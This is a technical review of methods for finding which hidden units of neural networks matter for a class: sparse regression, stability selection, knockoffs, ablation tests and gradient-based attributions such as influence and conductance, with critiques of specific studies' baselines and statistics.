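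Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor in a two-variable problem of this kind. Most methods assign the suppressor some importance, including gradients, SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance (shuffling a variable's values and measuring the loss of accuracy). Setting a variable's weight to zero, a simple form of ablation, also assigns it some importance. Activation patterns and a few other methods assign it exactly zero, which Wilming and colleagues think is because these methods use the statistics of the data as well as the model.

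Whether crediting a suppressor is an error depends on the question being asked. Wilming and colleagues require an important variable to be statistically associated with the target, a definition they call tentative. It considers one variable at a time, so it would also reject two filters that indicate a boat only when exactly one of them is active. The model does use the suppressor, and its accuracy falls without it. If a network's later layers subtract glare in the same way, filter 2 has causal relevance for "boat" without being associated with boats.

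*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) restates the case against crediting suppressors in terms of how people use explanations. A counterfactual explanation might recommend changing the suppressor, which would change the model's output but not the actual outcome. For example, if glare is the suppressor, removing it from a photograph of a boat would change the model's output, but the boat would still be there.

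It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations designed to contain suppressors, and says that their effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. I expect suppressors to be common among hidden units, since many filters share sources of variation such as brightness and contrast, but this is a guess.

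### The scale of the responses

A limit on the total size of the weights treats variables equally only if they have comparable scales, because a variable with smaller values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Oramas and colleagues divide each response by the total for its layer, so in VGG16 the average response is 1/64 in a layer of 64 filters and 1/4,096 in a layer of 4,096 neurons.

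Suppose a filter in the small layer and a neuron in the large one each have an average response for their layer, and both respond 50% more strongly to boats. The filter's response rises by 0.0078 and the neuron's by 0.00012. Adding 0.1 to the prediction for boats takes a weight of 12.8 on the filter and 819 on the neuron. The same relative change requires 64 times as much weight in the larger layer, so dividing responses by the layer total puts units in large layers at a disadvantage.

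This derivation predicts that the regression will mostly avoid the fully connected layers, but most of the units that Oramas and colleagues selected for ImageNet came from those layers. This is probably because the relative changes are not the same. Many neurons in fully connected layers are silent for most pictures. If 40 of the 4,096 neurons supply nearly all of a layer's total for one picture, each supplies about 1/40 of it, which is more than the 1/64 that the average filter supplies in the layer of 64. A neuron can easily overcome the handicap if it is active for boats and silent otherwise, but it cannot if it responds only somewhat more to boats.

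Escorcia and colleagues instead scale each unit so that its squared responses add up to 1 across all the images, which makes the size of the layer irrelevant. This is closer to standard practice in statistics. Van Cutsem and colleagues, for example, divide each variable by its standard deviation before applying a penalty. But Escorcia's scaling also amplifies units that almost never respond. A unit that responds to only three pictures, which all happen to show boats, ends up on the same scale as every other unit.

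Dividing by the layer total makes the responses in every layer add up to 1, so adding 0.01 to all the weights in one layer and subtracting 0.01 from all the weights in another leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhao and Yu's theorem for a fixed number of variables assumes that no such exact relation exists, so it does not strictly apply to a pool with several layers. The budget will usually still determine which of the equivalent sets of weights is chosen, because most shifts of this kind use up more weight.

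### What "relevant" means when one layer computes the next

Statisticians often define a relevant variable as one that helps predict the target even when all the other variables are known. This definition works poorly for a pool of units that spans several layers.

If the pool contains the complete response maps of an early layer, the later layers of a plain network such as VGG16 cannot add any information about the class, because they compute their responses only from these maps. Every later unit is then irrelevant by the definition, even one that responds only to boats. If the early layer is removed from the pool, the boat unit may become relevant again, although the network is the same.

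This conclusion does not apply to the regression of Oramas and colleagues, for two reasons. Neither has much to do with how the network recognises boats. First, the regression uses the norms of the maps, which discard location. Two edges that meet at a corner can give the same norms as two edges far apart, and a later filter may respond only to the corner. Second, the regression is linear, so it benefits when a later unit has already combined earlier responses nonlinearly. A late unit can therefore get a large weight because it makes the information easier to use, even if all that information was available earlier.

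Only the second reason applies to the two hidden fully connected layers, because a neuron's response there has no location to discard. The first layer's responses determine the second's almost completely, since normalisation removes only the first layer's overall strength. Hardly any neuron in the second layer could therefore pass a test for information beyond what the first provides.

CUTTIE avoids the problem by testing within one layer, but its results for units in different layers cannot be compared directly.

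### Sharing the weight, and repeating the selection

The simplest remedy for duplicates is Zou and Hastie's elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the lasso's penalty on the absolute weights. If the weights of two identical filters must total 0.8, the sum of their squares is 0.64 when one filter has all the weight and 0.32 when each has 0.4. The equal split is now the only solution, so the regression selects both filters or neither.

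This makes the list less arbitrary, but it doesn't provide an error rate or remove suppressors. In the glare example, a squared penalty of strength λ on its own gives filter 2 a weight of −a/(1 + λ), where a is the weight of filter 1. The penalty shrinks filter 2's weight but never makes it zero.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, repeats the lasso on random subsets of the data and keeps the variables that the lasso selects in most runs. Blicharz and Grunwald's repeated selection of BERT elements follows the same idea.

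One can bound the error of a version that splits the images into two random halves, runs the lasso on each, and repeats this many times. If the lasso selects a given irrelevant unit with probability p on one half, it selects the unit on both halves with probability p², because the halves share no images. For the unit to be selected in a share π of all the runs, it must be selected on both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits, which happens with probability at most p²/(2π − 1).

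VGG16 has 12,416 hidden units. If each run selects 100 of them, and irrelevant units are no more likely to be selected than the average unit, the probability that a run selects a given irrelevant unit is at most about 0.008. Keeping only the units selected in at least 90% of the runs then gives about one expected false selection in total.

The weak point is the assumption about irrelevant units, which the water filter from the first example violates. With plenty of data and a budget below 2, the lasso selects that filter in practically every run, so it passes any threshold. Repeating the selection protects against random sampling errors but does not correct systematic ones.

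Duplicates cause the reverse problem. If the lasso picks one of two identical filters at random, each appears in about half the runs, and a threshold of 90% excludes both, however strongly they indicate the class. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) deals with this by comparing the sets of predictions that one can build from the selected variables, instead of the variables' names. Two identical filters give the same set, so swapping them does not count as instability. The method can return several stable lists, which is appropriate when the data are not enough to choose between them.

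Researchers can also perturb something other than the sample. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) reports how often each variable remains selected across randomised refits, which require less computation than subsampling, and notes that the choice of randomisation determines what "stable" means.

*RACE* (2026) suggests how much data a stable list needs in a language model. It ranks the neurons of Qwen3-4B by a score computed on programming problems, and compares the top 1% from a subset of the problems with the top 1% from all 378. In the model's MLP layers, 58% of the neurons on either list were on both when the subset had 10 problems, 82% with 100 and 92% with 300. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because each subset is part of the full set and the overlap must reach 100% once the subset includes every problem. *RACE* also selects neurons by ranking, which avoids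 the lasso's arbitrary choice between duplicates.

### Comparing each unit with a fake copy

Knockoffs control the share of false selections directly. For each variable, the method generates a fake copy, or knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other variables as the original but no information about the target beyond what the originals contain. It then fits a regression to the originals and knockoffs together. If a variable is irrelevant given the others, its knockoff is as likely as the original to get the larger weight.

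Let W be the absolute weight of the original minus that of its knockoff. For irrelevant variables, positive and negative values of W are equally likely, so the number of variables with W at or below −t estimates how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule selects all variables with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected, is then at most q. The model-X version, published by Candès and colleagues in 2018, guarantees this without assuming anything about how the target depends on the variables. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains that this version instead assumes that the joint distribution of the variables is known.

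Most work that combines knockoffs with neural networks selects input variables, as do *DeepPINK* (2018) and the algorithm in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs inside a network, to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses from a few active elements, called latents.

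The network was Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in one layer, without using the labels, and then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents, so by the formula at most 11 latents had a W at or below the negative of the threshold.

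The guarantee limits the proportion of false positives on average over many repetitions, and any single list can contain more. Enkhbayar's statement that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives is therefore too strong. It is also doubtful that the guarantee holds here, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution, while latents are zero much of the time. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy of it is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the original, but the method requires the two to be interchangeable.

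A latent can fail the test because its signal is too weak to detect or because other latents carry the same information, so the other 75% are not necessarily noise or spurious correlations either. If two filters are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so a perfect test would select neither. Near-duplicates also weaken the test for all the other latents, because this construction uses a single setting for how far every knockoff may differ from its original. One closely correlated group forces that setting down, which makes the knockoffs of unrelated latents near-copies of their originals too.

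Selecting a suppressor, however, can be correct by the standard of knockoffs. Glare does not indicate boats, but knowing the amount of glare helps to tell whether a hull caused the response of filter 1. Filter 2 is therefore relevant given filter 1, and a valid knockoff procedure may select it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a statistical association with the labels need not imply causal importance, and recommends combining the selection with interventions on the model.

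## What happens when the selected units are removed

Three studies set the units selected by sparse regression to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random units. In all three, removing the selected units reduced accuracy more. It is less certain whether the units selected for a class matter for that class, because only one study clearly removed the units for one class and then tested that class.

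### Removing the units for many targets at once

Escorcia and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, on AlexNet. They pooled the responses that the regression had selected for all 25 attributes and set them to zero. They then measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores, on ImageNet's validation set. As a control, they removed as many randomly chosen responses from each layer as the regression had selected there, and averaged the results over 10 draws. Matching the layers is important because most of the network's 660,000 responses are positions in convolutional maps, and losing a thousand of those is much less serious than losing a thousand neurons from a layer of 4,096.

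Removing the selected responses and removing random ones both reduced accuracy steeply as the budget grew. Removing the selected responses reduced it more, with a gap of more than 20 percentage points at some budgets. The comparison is most informative at small budgets. At μ = 100, the pooled selection contains about 20% of all responses and more than 80% of the neurons in the two hidden fully connected layers, and beyond that budget the network can no longer distinguish objects. The random control also becomes less useful, because a random 80% of a layer will include about 80% of the selected neurons.

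This pooled test shows that the network needs these responses to recognise objects in general. In a second test, which bears more directly on single classes, Escorcia and colleagues removed the responses for one group of attributes at a time and ranked the object classes by how much average precision they lost. The table gives three of the five most affected and three of the five least affected classes for each group, with the change in average precision.

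| Attributes removed | Most affected | Least affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, brown, furry | Indri (−0.50), Chesapeake Bay retriever (−0.38), gazelle (−0.33) | Wing (+0.06), chain (+0.05), bathtub (+0.04) |
| Green, red, orange, yellow | Butternut squash (−0.50), pomegranate (−0.42), acorn (−0.36) | Wing (+0.06), American chameleon (+0.05), sports car (+0.05) |
| Grey, metallic, shiny | Crane (−0.63), police van (−0.58), yawl (−0.51) | Packet (−0.02), rapeseed (−0.02), hamster (−0.03) |

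The pattern is striking, but not perfect. The American chameleon is usually bright green, yet the class lost nothing when the responses for "green" were removed. These examples are also the extremes of a ranking of 1,000 classes, so they don't show how well the pattern holds for the classes in between.

The result for "furry" has two other possible explanations. The responses selected for it may be responses to dogs and other mammals, in which case removing them would hurt recognition of retrievers whether or not the network represents fur as such. Alternatively, the result may come from the output layer, which was included in the candidate pool. Escorcia and colleagues do not mention exempting that layer from the ablation. If the regression predicted "furry" partly from the network's own scores for furry animals, setting those scores to zero would directly destroy accuracy on these classes,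 without involving any hidden unit. This could explain much of the table, but not the gap between selected and random responses in the pooled test, since the random sets removed just as many class scores.

Oramas and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the layers next to the output from the pool. They also use the classes as targets and remove whole filters. For each of their four networks, they compared a list selected from all layers, a list selected from the convolutional layers only, and random filters from the same layers. With μ = 10, the first two lists contained 92 and 101 filters in one network, 46 and 28 in another, 104 and 111 in a third, and 248 and 180 in the last. Removing the selected filters reduced mean accuracy more than removing random ones. They report the drops only in a graph, so the result is better evidence for the order of the three sets than for the size of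 the differences.

Oramas and colleagues take the greater damage from removing the units on the all-layer list as a sign that the fully connected layers hold important information. The lengths of the lists partly support this. In two of the networks, the all-layer list was shorter, but removing its units still did more damage. In the other two, it was longer, by 18 and by 68 filters, and that alone may explain the greater damage.

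They give one count per network and pool, which suggests that they merged the lists for all the classes. If they also removed all the filters in each merged list at once, the test cannot show that the filters selected for "boat" matter for boats, because swapping the "boat" and "horse" lists would give the same result.

### One class at a time

In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) ran the required test to evaluate their own selection method, which searches for patterns in heatmaps instead of using the regression.

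The method first uses Grad-CAM, which turns the maps of the last convolutional layer into a heatmap of the regions that support the predicted class. It tries many random windows on the heatmap, keeps the one that covers the most heat, erases that region from the heatmap, and repeats. It then blacks out the matching patches in the picture, one at a time, and stops collecting patches when the class score barely differs from one to the next. For each patch it keeps, it records the predicted class and the 5, 10 or 25 filters that respond most strongly inside the patch.

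The result is a large collection of short lists, like a supermarket's records of which products customers bought together. An algorithm made for such records finds sets of filters that appear together in more than half of the lists for a class. Each set becomes a rule, such as "filters 92, 274 and 288 indicate Siberian husky". The method scores each rule by multiplying its support by its confidence. Support is the share of lists that contain both the filters and the class. Confidence is the share of lists with those filters that also have the class. The method keeps the ten highest-scoring rules for each class.

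Suppose there are 1,000 patches, 100 of them from boat pictures. Two hull filters appear together in the lists of 60 boat patches and 20 other patches, and a water filter appears in the lists of 80 boat patches and 240 others. The hull rule has a support of 0.06 and a confidence of 60/80 = 0.75, for a score of 0.045. The water rule has more support, at 0.08, but it scores only 0.02 because the water filter appears in the lists of so many other patches that the rule's confidence is 80/320 = 0.25.

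Rule mining puts two filters with the same response in the same lists, whereas the lasso regression tends not to select a second filter that responds like one it has already selected. This difference affects the ablation results.

Meynen and colleagues set the filters selected for one class to zero and measured the network's accuracy on pictures of that class. They repeated this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the results. They restricted the regression to the last convolutional layer so that both methods chose from the same filters. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of filters removed per class.

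| Filters removed | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.59% (0) | 76.13% (0) |
| Random | 71.39% (10) | 76.08% (10) |
| Regression | 50.53% (5.40) | 69.74% (5.44) |
| Rule mining, top 5 per patch | 55.17% (6.79) | 71.11% (6.79) |
| Rule mining, top 10 per patch | 45.67% (10.20) | 68.63% (10.20) |
| Rule mining, top 25 per patch | 53.91% (8.80) | 71.26% (8.80) |

Removing the selected units provides the best evidence so far that regression on the training labels finds units causally relevant to a class. In VGG16, removing the roughly five filters selected for a class lowers accuracy on that class by an average of 21 percentage points. Removing ten random filters lowers it by 0.2 points, hardly more than the reported margin of 0.17.

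Meynen and colleagues emphasise that rule mining with the top 10 filters gives the lowest accuracy in both networks, but it also removes almost twice as many filters as the regression. The other two versions of rule mining also remove more filters than the regression, yet they reduce accuracy less. In VGG16, accuracy falls by 3.9 points per filter removed with the regression and by 2.5 with the best version of rule mining. In ResNet50, the figures are 1.2 and 0.7. These averages are crude, since the damage need not grow in proportion to the number of filters removed. A fair comparison would let the regression also select about ten filters per class.

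All three versions of rule mining remove the same average number of filters in both networks, to two decimal places, although the last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 filters and that of VGG16 only 512. This would be a remarkable coincidence, so the counts for one network may be a copying error. The difference in layer size may also help explain why ResNet50 loses so much less. Ten filters are 2% of the layer in VGG16 but only 0.5% in ResNet50, where the evidence for a class could be spread over more filters.

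### Random filters are easy to beat

Removing a random set of filters is a weak baseline for testing a selection method. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three small networks on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Each had three convolutional layers with 64 filters and two hidden fully connected layers with 512 neurons. Removing smaller random shares of a layer, starting at 10%, changed accuracy so little that they reported results for removing half. If networks tolerate random damage this well, a selection method can beat the random baseline just by avoiding filters that have little effect on accuracy.

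A more demanding control would remove the filters with the strongest average response across pictures of all classes. This control matters most for rule mining, which begins with the strongest responses in each patch, so it may select some filters that the network needs for nearly every class.

Meynen and colleagues could not have noticed this, because they measured accuracy only on the class whose filters they had removed. Suppose removing the boat filters lowers accuracy on boats by 21 points. The filters are specific to boats if the other classes lose 0.1 of a point on average, but useful for recognizing images in general if the other classes lose 20 points. The table above would show the same number in both cases.

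The paper's examples suggest that the selected filters are only partly specific to a class. In ResNet50, filters 1583 and 1634 appear in the rules for Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, so removing the filters for huskies probably makes the network worse at recognizing malamutes too. Another pair of filters responds mostly to fish, but also to two patches from pictures of ambulances.

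The obvious remedy is to test every class after each removal. The effect on boats of removing the filters selected for "horse" or "aeroplane" is also a much better baseline than the effect of removing random filters. These tests need not take much computation. Removing filters from the last convolutional layer does not affect earlier layers, so one can store the last convolutional layer's responses once and recompute only the few steps after it.

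The baseline should also be specific to each class, because some classes are more fragile than others. When Meyes and colleagues removed a random half of the first layer in the network for Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 percentage points and another only 0.4. A drop of 20 points would be unremarkable for the first class but very remarkable for the second. In the network for digits, the 7 lost the most and the 3 the least, although both were equally well separated from the other digits. Meynen and colleagues average over 1,000 classes, which is fine for comparing methods but does not show which classes the selected filters matter for.

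### Zero, the average, or another picture's response

All of these studies remove a unit by making its output zero. Part of the resulting damage may come from the zero itself.

The water filter from the earlier example averages 6 on boats and 2 on everything else. One picture in ten shows a boat, so the filter's overall average is 2.4. The table shows what two kinds of ablation do to the boat score, assuming the network adds the filter's response directly to that score.

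| Ablation | Boat pictures | Other pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the response to 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Hold the response at 2.4 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

Setting the filter to zero or holding it at its average removes its advantage of 4 for boat pictures, so it no longer helps to separate boats from other things. Setting it to zero also lowers the boat score of every picture by a further 2.4, so the network will answer "boat" less often. Accuracy on boat pictures then falls both because the network has lost information about boats and because its boat scores are lower for all pictures. A filter that adds 3 to the boat score of every picture carries no information about which pictures show boats, but setting it to zero would still reduce accuracy on boats, while holding it at its average would change nothing.

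The same effect can also improve accuracy. In their clothing network, Meyes and colleagues found a few units whose removal did so for one class. They suggest that ablation might be used to fine-tune networks. It may, but one would first have to check the other classes, because a network that gives one answer more often will get more pictures of that class right and more pictures of other classes wrong.

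Average precision, which Escorcia and colleagues used for their attribute groups, avoids most of this problem because it is based on ranking. It depends on whether pictures of a class score higher than other pictures, and lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Their results for single classes are therefore less affected by this problem than results based on accuracy.

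The average is not always a natural value either. A filter that gives 24 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest has an average of 2.4, which it never produces. Resampling ablation replaces the response with the filter's response to another, randomly chosen picture. The later layers then receive only values that the filter does produce, about as often as usual. But the result depends on which pictures are drawn, so one has to repeat the test many times.

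None of the three options keeps the whole network in a normal state. If five boat filters are set to zero while the others still respond to a boat, the later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training. Some of the damage would then come from how these layers handle unfamiliar input. This is more of a concern for VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, than for ResNet50, which only averages each map and takes a weighted sum. If the maps that Meynen and colleagues zeroed are the ones that enter this sum, removing a filter only subtracts its contribution from each class score. ResNet50's drop from 76.13% to 69.74% would then be easier to interpret than VGG16's, although it is smaller.

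### A unit with a backup

So far the worry has been that ablation exaggerates a unit's importance. It can also miss it completely.

Suppose a network outputs "boat" whenever the responses of two filters add up to at least 1, and each filter gives 1 for every boat and 0 for everything else. The sum for a boat is then 2. If either filter is removed, the sum is 1 and the network still recognises every boat. If both are removed, the sum is 0 and it recognises none. Each filter therefore appears irrelevant when tested alone, even though the network relies entirely on the two of them to recognise boats.

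If the threshold is 2 instead of 1, removing either filter is enough to lose every boat. Each filter then seems to be responsible for 100% of the accuracy, so the drops from single removals can't be added up as shares of the total. One solution is to average a filter's effect over many sets of other removed filters, as Shapley values do.

Backups are a particular problem for the lasso because it may select only one of two identical filters. Removing the selected filter then leaves its backup in place, so the list appears useless even though the lasso chose correctly. Rule mining would list both filters, so removing its list would do the full damage. Some of the damage done by the longer mined lists may come from such duplicates. That would be a reason to prefer the longer lists for ablation, but not when a person needs a short list to read.

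In real networks, redundancy also makes a small drop hard to interpret. Meyes and colleagues give two possible explanations for why removing half a layer had so little effect on recognition of the digit 3. The network may need few units to recognise a 3, or it may have many that do the same job. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two. They also point out that removing a single unit does not show whether the unit is important by itself or is just one step on an important path through the network.

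Removing everything except the selected units is a useful second test. In the example with a threshold of 1, keeping either filter alone is enough to recognise every boat, which the single removals did not show. Escorcia and colleagues considered this test but decided against it because keeping so few responses would shut down most of the network and teach them little. That objection is good when the selection covers all layers, but it is weaker within one layer, where Bau and colleagues showed that 20 filters were nearly enough to recognise ski resorts.

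### Do selective units matter more?

Ablation results appear to conflict on whether class-selective units matter more than other units. If they did not, there would be little point in looking for units that indicate a class.

According to Meyes and colleagues' summary, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that highly selective units are not necessarily more important for the overall task than unselective ones. In the network Zhou and colleagues studied, removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to accuracy on the worst-affected class.

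These findings are compatible. In a network with 100 equally common classes, for example, removing a selective unit might lower accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and leave the others unchanged, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 points. Removing an unselective unit might lower accuracy by 1 point on every class, and therefore overall. The unselective unit is then more than three times as important for the whole network, but the selective unit is thirty times as important for its class. Judged by overall accuracy alone, even the 20 filters that Bau and colleagues kept for ski resorts would look almost unimportant.

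Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead rewarded or penalised selectivity while the network was learning. They found that networks can do well with much less of it, and that forcing them to have more made them worse. This is a strong argument against the view that a network must have selective units to classify well. It is weaker evidence about a network that has already been trained in the usual way. Such a network may still depend on a boat filter it has learned, even though a network that learned without one has found some other way to recognise boats.

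Meyes and colleagues conclude that neither a unit's selectivity nor the damage from removing it is enough on its own to establish its importance. They base this on three maps of all the units in a network, coloured by response, selectivity and the effect of removal. Different clusters stand out in each map. The comparison is mostly by eye and covers a few example classes, so it shows that the measures differ but not by how much.

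For someone who wants to know how a network recognises boats, accuracy on boats is the right measure, and by that measure selectivity is a reasonable guide to which filters matter. Selectivity also takes very little computation, since it requires only the mean responses and no regression. The filters with the highest selectivity for boats would therefore be a much better baseline for the lasso than random filters, but none of the three ablation studies of regression included them.

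## Selecting units by their effect on the class score

Ablation can also be used to select units. Instead of fitting a regression and then checking the units it lists, one could remove every unit in turn and keep those whose removal most reduces the network's performance on the class. For VGG16 this takes 12,416 test runs, and it misses any unit whose role other units can fill. Several other methods estimate the same kind of effect from what the later layers compute from a unit's response, so they count a unit that indicates boats as important only if the network's score for "boat" depends on it.

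### Exact contributions in the last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to the class score can be calculated exactly. The network multiplies each unit's response by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score, so a unit's contribution is its weight times its response. The table shows this calculation for three units and the class "boat".

| Unit | Weight | Mean response, boats | Mean response, all images | Contribution, boats | Contribution, all images | Difference |
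| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Unit 3 contributes the most to the boat score, but on average it contributes just as much when the picture shows something else, so it acts like a constant. Boat pictures score 0.4 higher than the average picture, and all of that increase comes from unit 1. Ranking the units by how much more they contribute for boat pictures than for the average picture therefore shows which units help the network tell boats from other things.

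A unit's mean response can hide differences within a class, though. If unit 3 responds with 4 to sailing boats and 0 to tankers, it has a large effect on which boats the network recognises, even though its mean response to boats is the same as to everything else.

A unit's weight for one class is informative only in comparison with its weights for other classes. If unit 1 has a weight of 2 for both "boat" and "pier", it does not help the network choose "boat" over "pier". Adding the same number to a unit's weights for all classes changes every score by the same amount, so the network's answers stay the same.

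### Making the selected units the decision rule

The final layer is itself a linear classifier fitted to the labels during training. It resembles the regression of Oramas and colleagues but has no sparsity constraint, so nearly every unit has a nonzero weight for every class.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer with a sparse one and kept the rest of the trained network. They standardised the responses of the last hidden layer and fitted new classifiers to them with the elastic net, using a series of penalties from strong to weak. They chose the sparsest classifier whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. Their solver fits the whole series for ImageNet within hours on one graphics processor.

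In the resulting network, a unit with a weight of zero for "boat" cannot affect the boat score. The regression of Oramas and colleagues does not guarantee this, because the original network may still use a unit that the regression left out.

On ImageNet, a final layer can be accurate while using only about 20 of the 2,048 units for each class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the ordinary (dense) and sparse layers when they use all their units, only the k units with the largest weights, or only the remaining units.

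| Task | k | Dense, all | Dense, top k | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top k | Sparse, rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Ten kinds of place | 10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.72 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 | 50.00 |

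Sparsity costs 1.8 points on ImageNet and 5.9 on places, while on insulting comments the sparse layer is 4.4 points better.

The dense columns give a reason not to pick the important units directly from an ordinary final layer. For film reviews, a model using only the five units with the largest weights does little better than guessing, and removing those five causes a drop of only 0.2 points. This ranking uses only the weights. A ranking by contribution might do better, but Wong and colleagues did not test one.

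People also found the sparse layer easier to understand. Online workers saw pictures of what five units in a layer respond to, without the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs fitted best. Their choice matched the model's highest-scoring photograph in 63% of cases with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Random guessing would match it in 33% of cases.

However, the sparse network is a new classifier and may behave differently from the original. Wong and colleagues studied a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse version, such words counted as evidence that a comment was *not* toxic. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their scores from 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51 to 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45. The scores started just above the threshold of 0.5 and moved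 by at most 0.06, although Wong and colleagues call this a strong impact. The test used the sparse version, so the original model may be more or less sensitive to these words.

### The slope of the score

In deeper layers, a unit's response passes through further nonlinear steps before it reaches the score, so no fixed weight describes its effect. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the response increases slightly.

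Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average this gradient over a chosen set of pictures. They split the network into a part h that computes the layer's responses z from the picture x, and a part g that computes the output from z. The internal influence of unit j is

χ_j = average of ∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x), over the pictures x in the set.

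If the set contains all the boat pictures, the result describes the class. One forward and one backward pass per picture give the influence of every unit in the layer, so this method is among those that need the least computation. One can also replace the class score with the difference between two scores. When the "convertible" score was subtracted from the "sports car" score, the most influential filter in one layer of VGG16 responded mostly to the roof.

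In the last hidden layer, a unit's influence on the class score is its weight, so the three units above have influences of 2, −1 and 0.5. Influence does not depend on how strongly a unit responds, so a unit that does not respond to any boat can still rank first.

To test the ranking, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential of the 4,096 neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer and set the others to zero. They kept both neurons that raise the class score and neurons that lower it. On average over five random classes, the full network recognised 46% of the pictures of the class, while the reduced networks recognised 81% with less than a quarter of the neurons. As few as 1% of the neurons were enough to match the full network. When the neurons were chosen by their average response instead, the reduced networks recognised 57% and needed at least half of the neurons to match the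 full network.

The comparison between influence and average response is fair, and it supports influence. The improvement over the full network is less surprising. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of neurons and kept the one with the best recall, and a network that retains mainly the neurons for one class will tend to predict that class more often. They report no false alarms for any of the networks, but perfect precision on all five classes from a 1,000-class classifier suggests that the other test pictures were few or easy.

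### Fading the picture in

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can be zero even when the score depends entirely on the unit. Suppose the boat score equals the response of a hull filter, up to a maximum of 1, and the filter's response to a picture is 2. A slightly higher or lower response would leave the score at 1, so the gradient is 0. But removing the filter would lower the score from 1 to 0.

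Conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, solves this by starting from a black picture and fading in the real one. Let α run from 0 (black) to 1 (the full picture), let F be the score and y the unit's response. The conductance is

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

At each step, the method multiplies the change in the response by the gradient of the score at that point, then adds up the products to get the conductance. In the hull example, the response rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second, so the conductance is 1, which is the amount the filter adds to the score.

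The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the scores of the real picture and the black one. If the last hidden layer outputs only zeros for a black picture, the conductances there are the contributions in the table above (0.6, −0.2 and 1.0), so unit 3 still comes first. In Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that one filter that highlights glare and another that highlights red regions had high conductance for pictures of different classes.

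Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other rankings of filters. One uses the response alone, one multiplies the response by the gradient, and one, a version of internal influence, averages the gradient along the path from black. The table first gives the correlation of each ranking with the drop in the score after ablation, over 100 pictures. The other columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on only the chosen filters, to show whether they predict the class. For this test, 5, 10 or 20 filters were selected for a group of five classes, and the accuracy was averaged over four groups.

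| Ranking | Correlation with ablation | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response | 0.07 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Response × gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

The strength of a filter's response is almost no guide to its effect on the class score. Multiplying the response by the gradient agrees best with ablation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this is partly an artefact, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance does best on the prediction test, most clearly with five filters. Its lead of about 3 points with 20 filters is weak evidence, because each group had at most 100 test pictures.

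Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's answer after an average of 3.7 removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 pictures.

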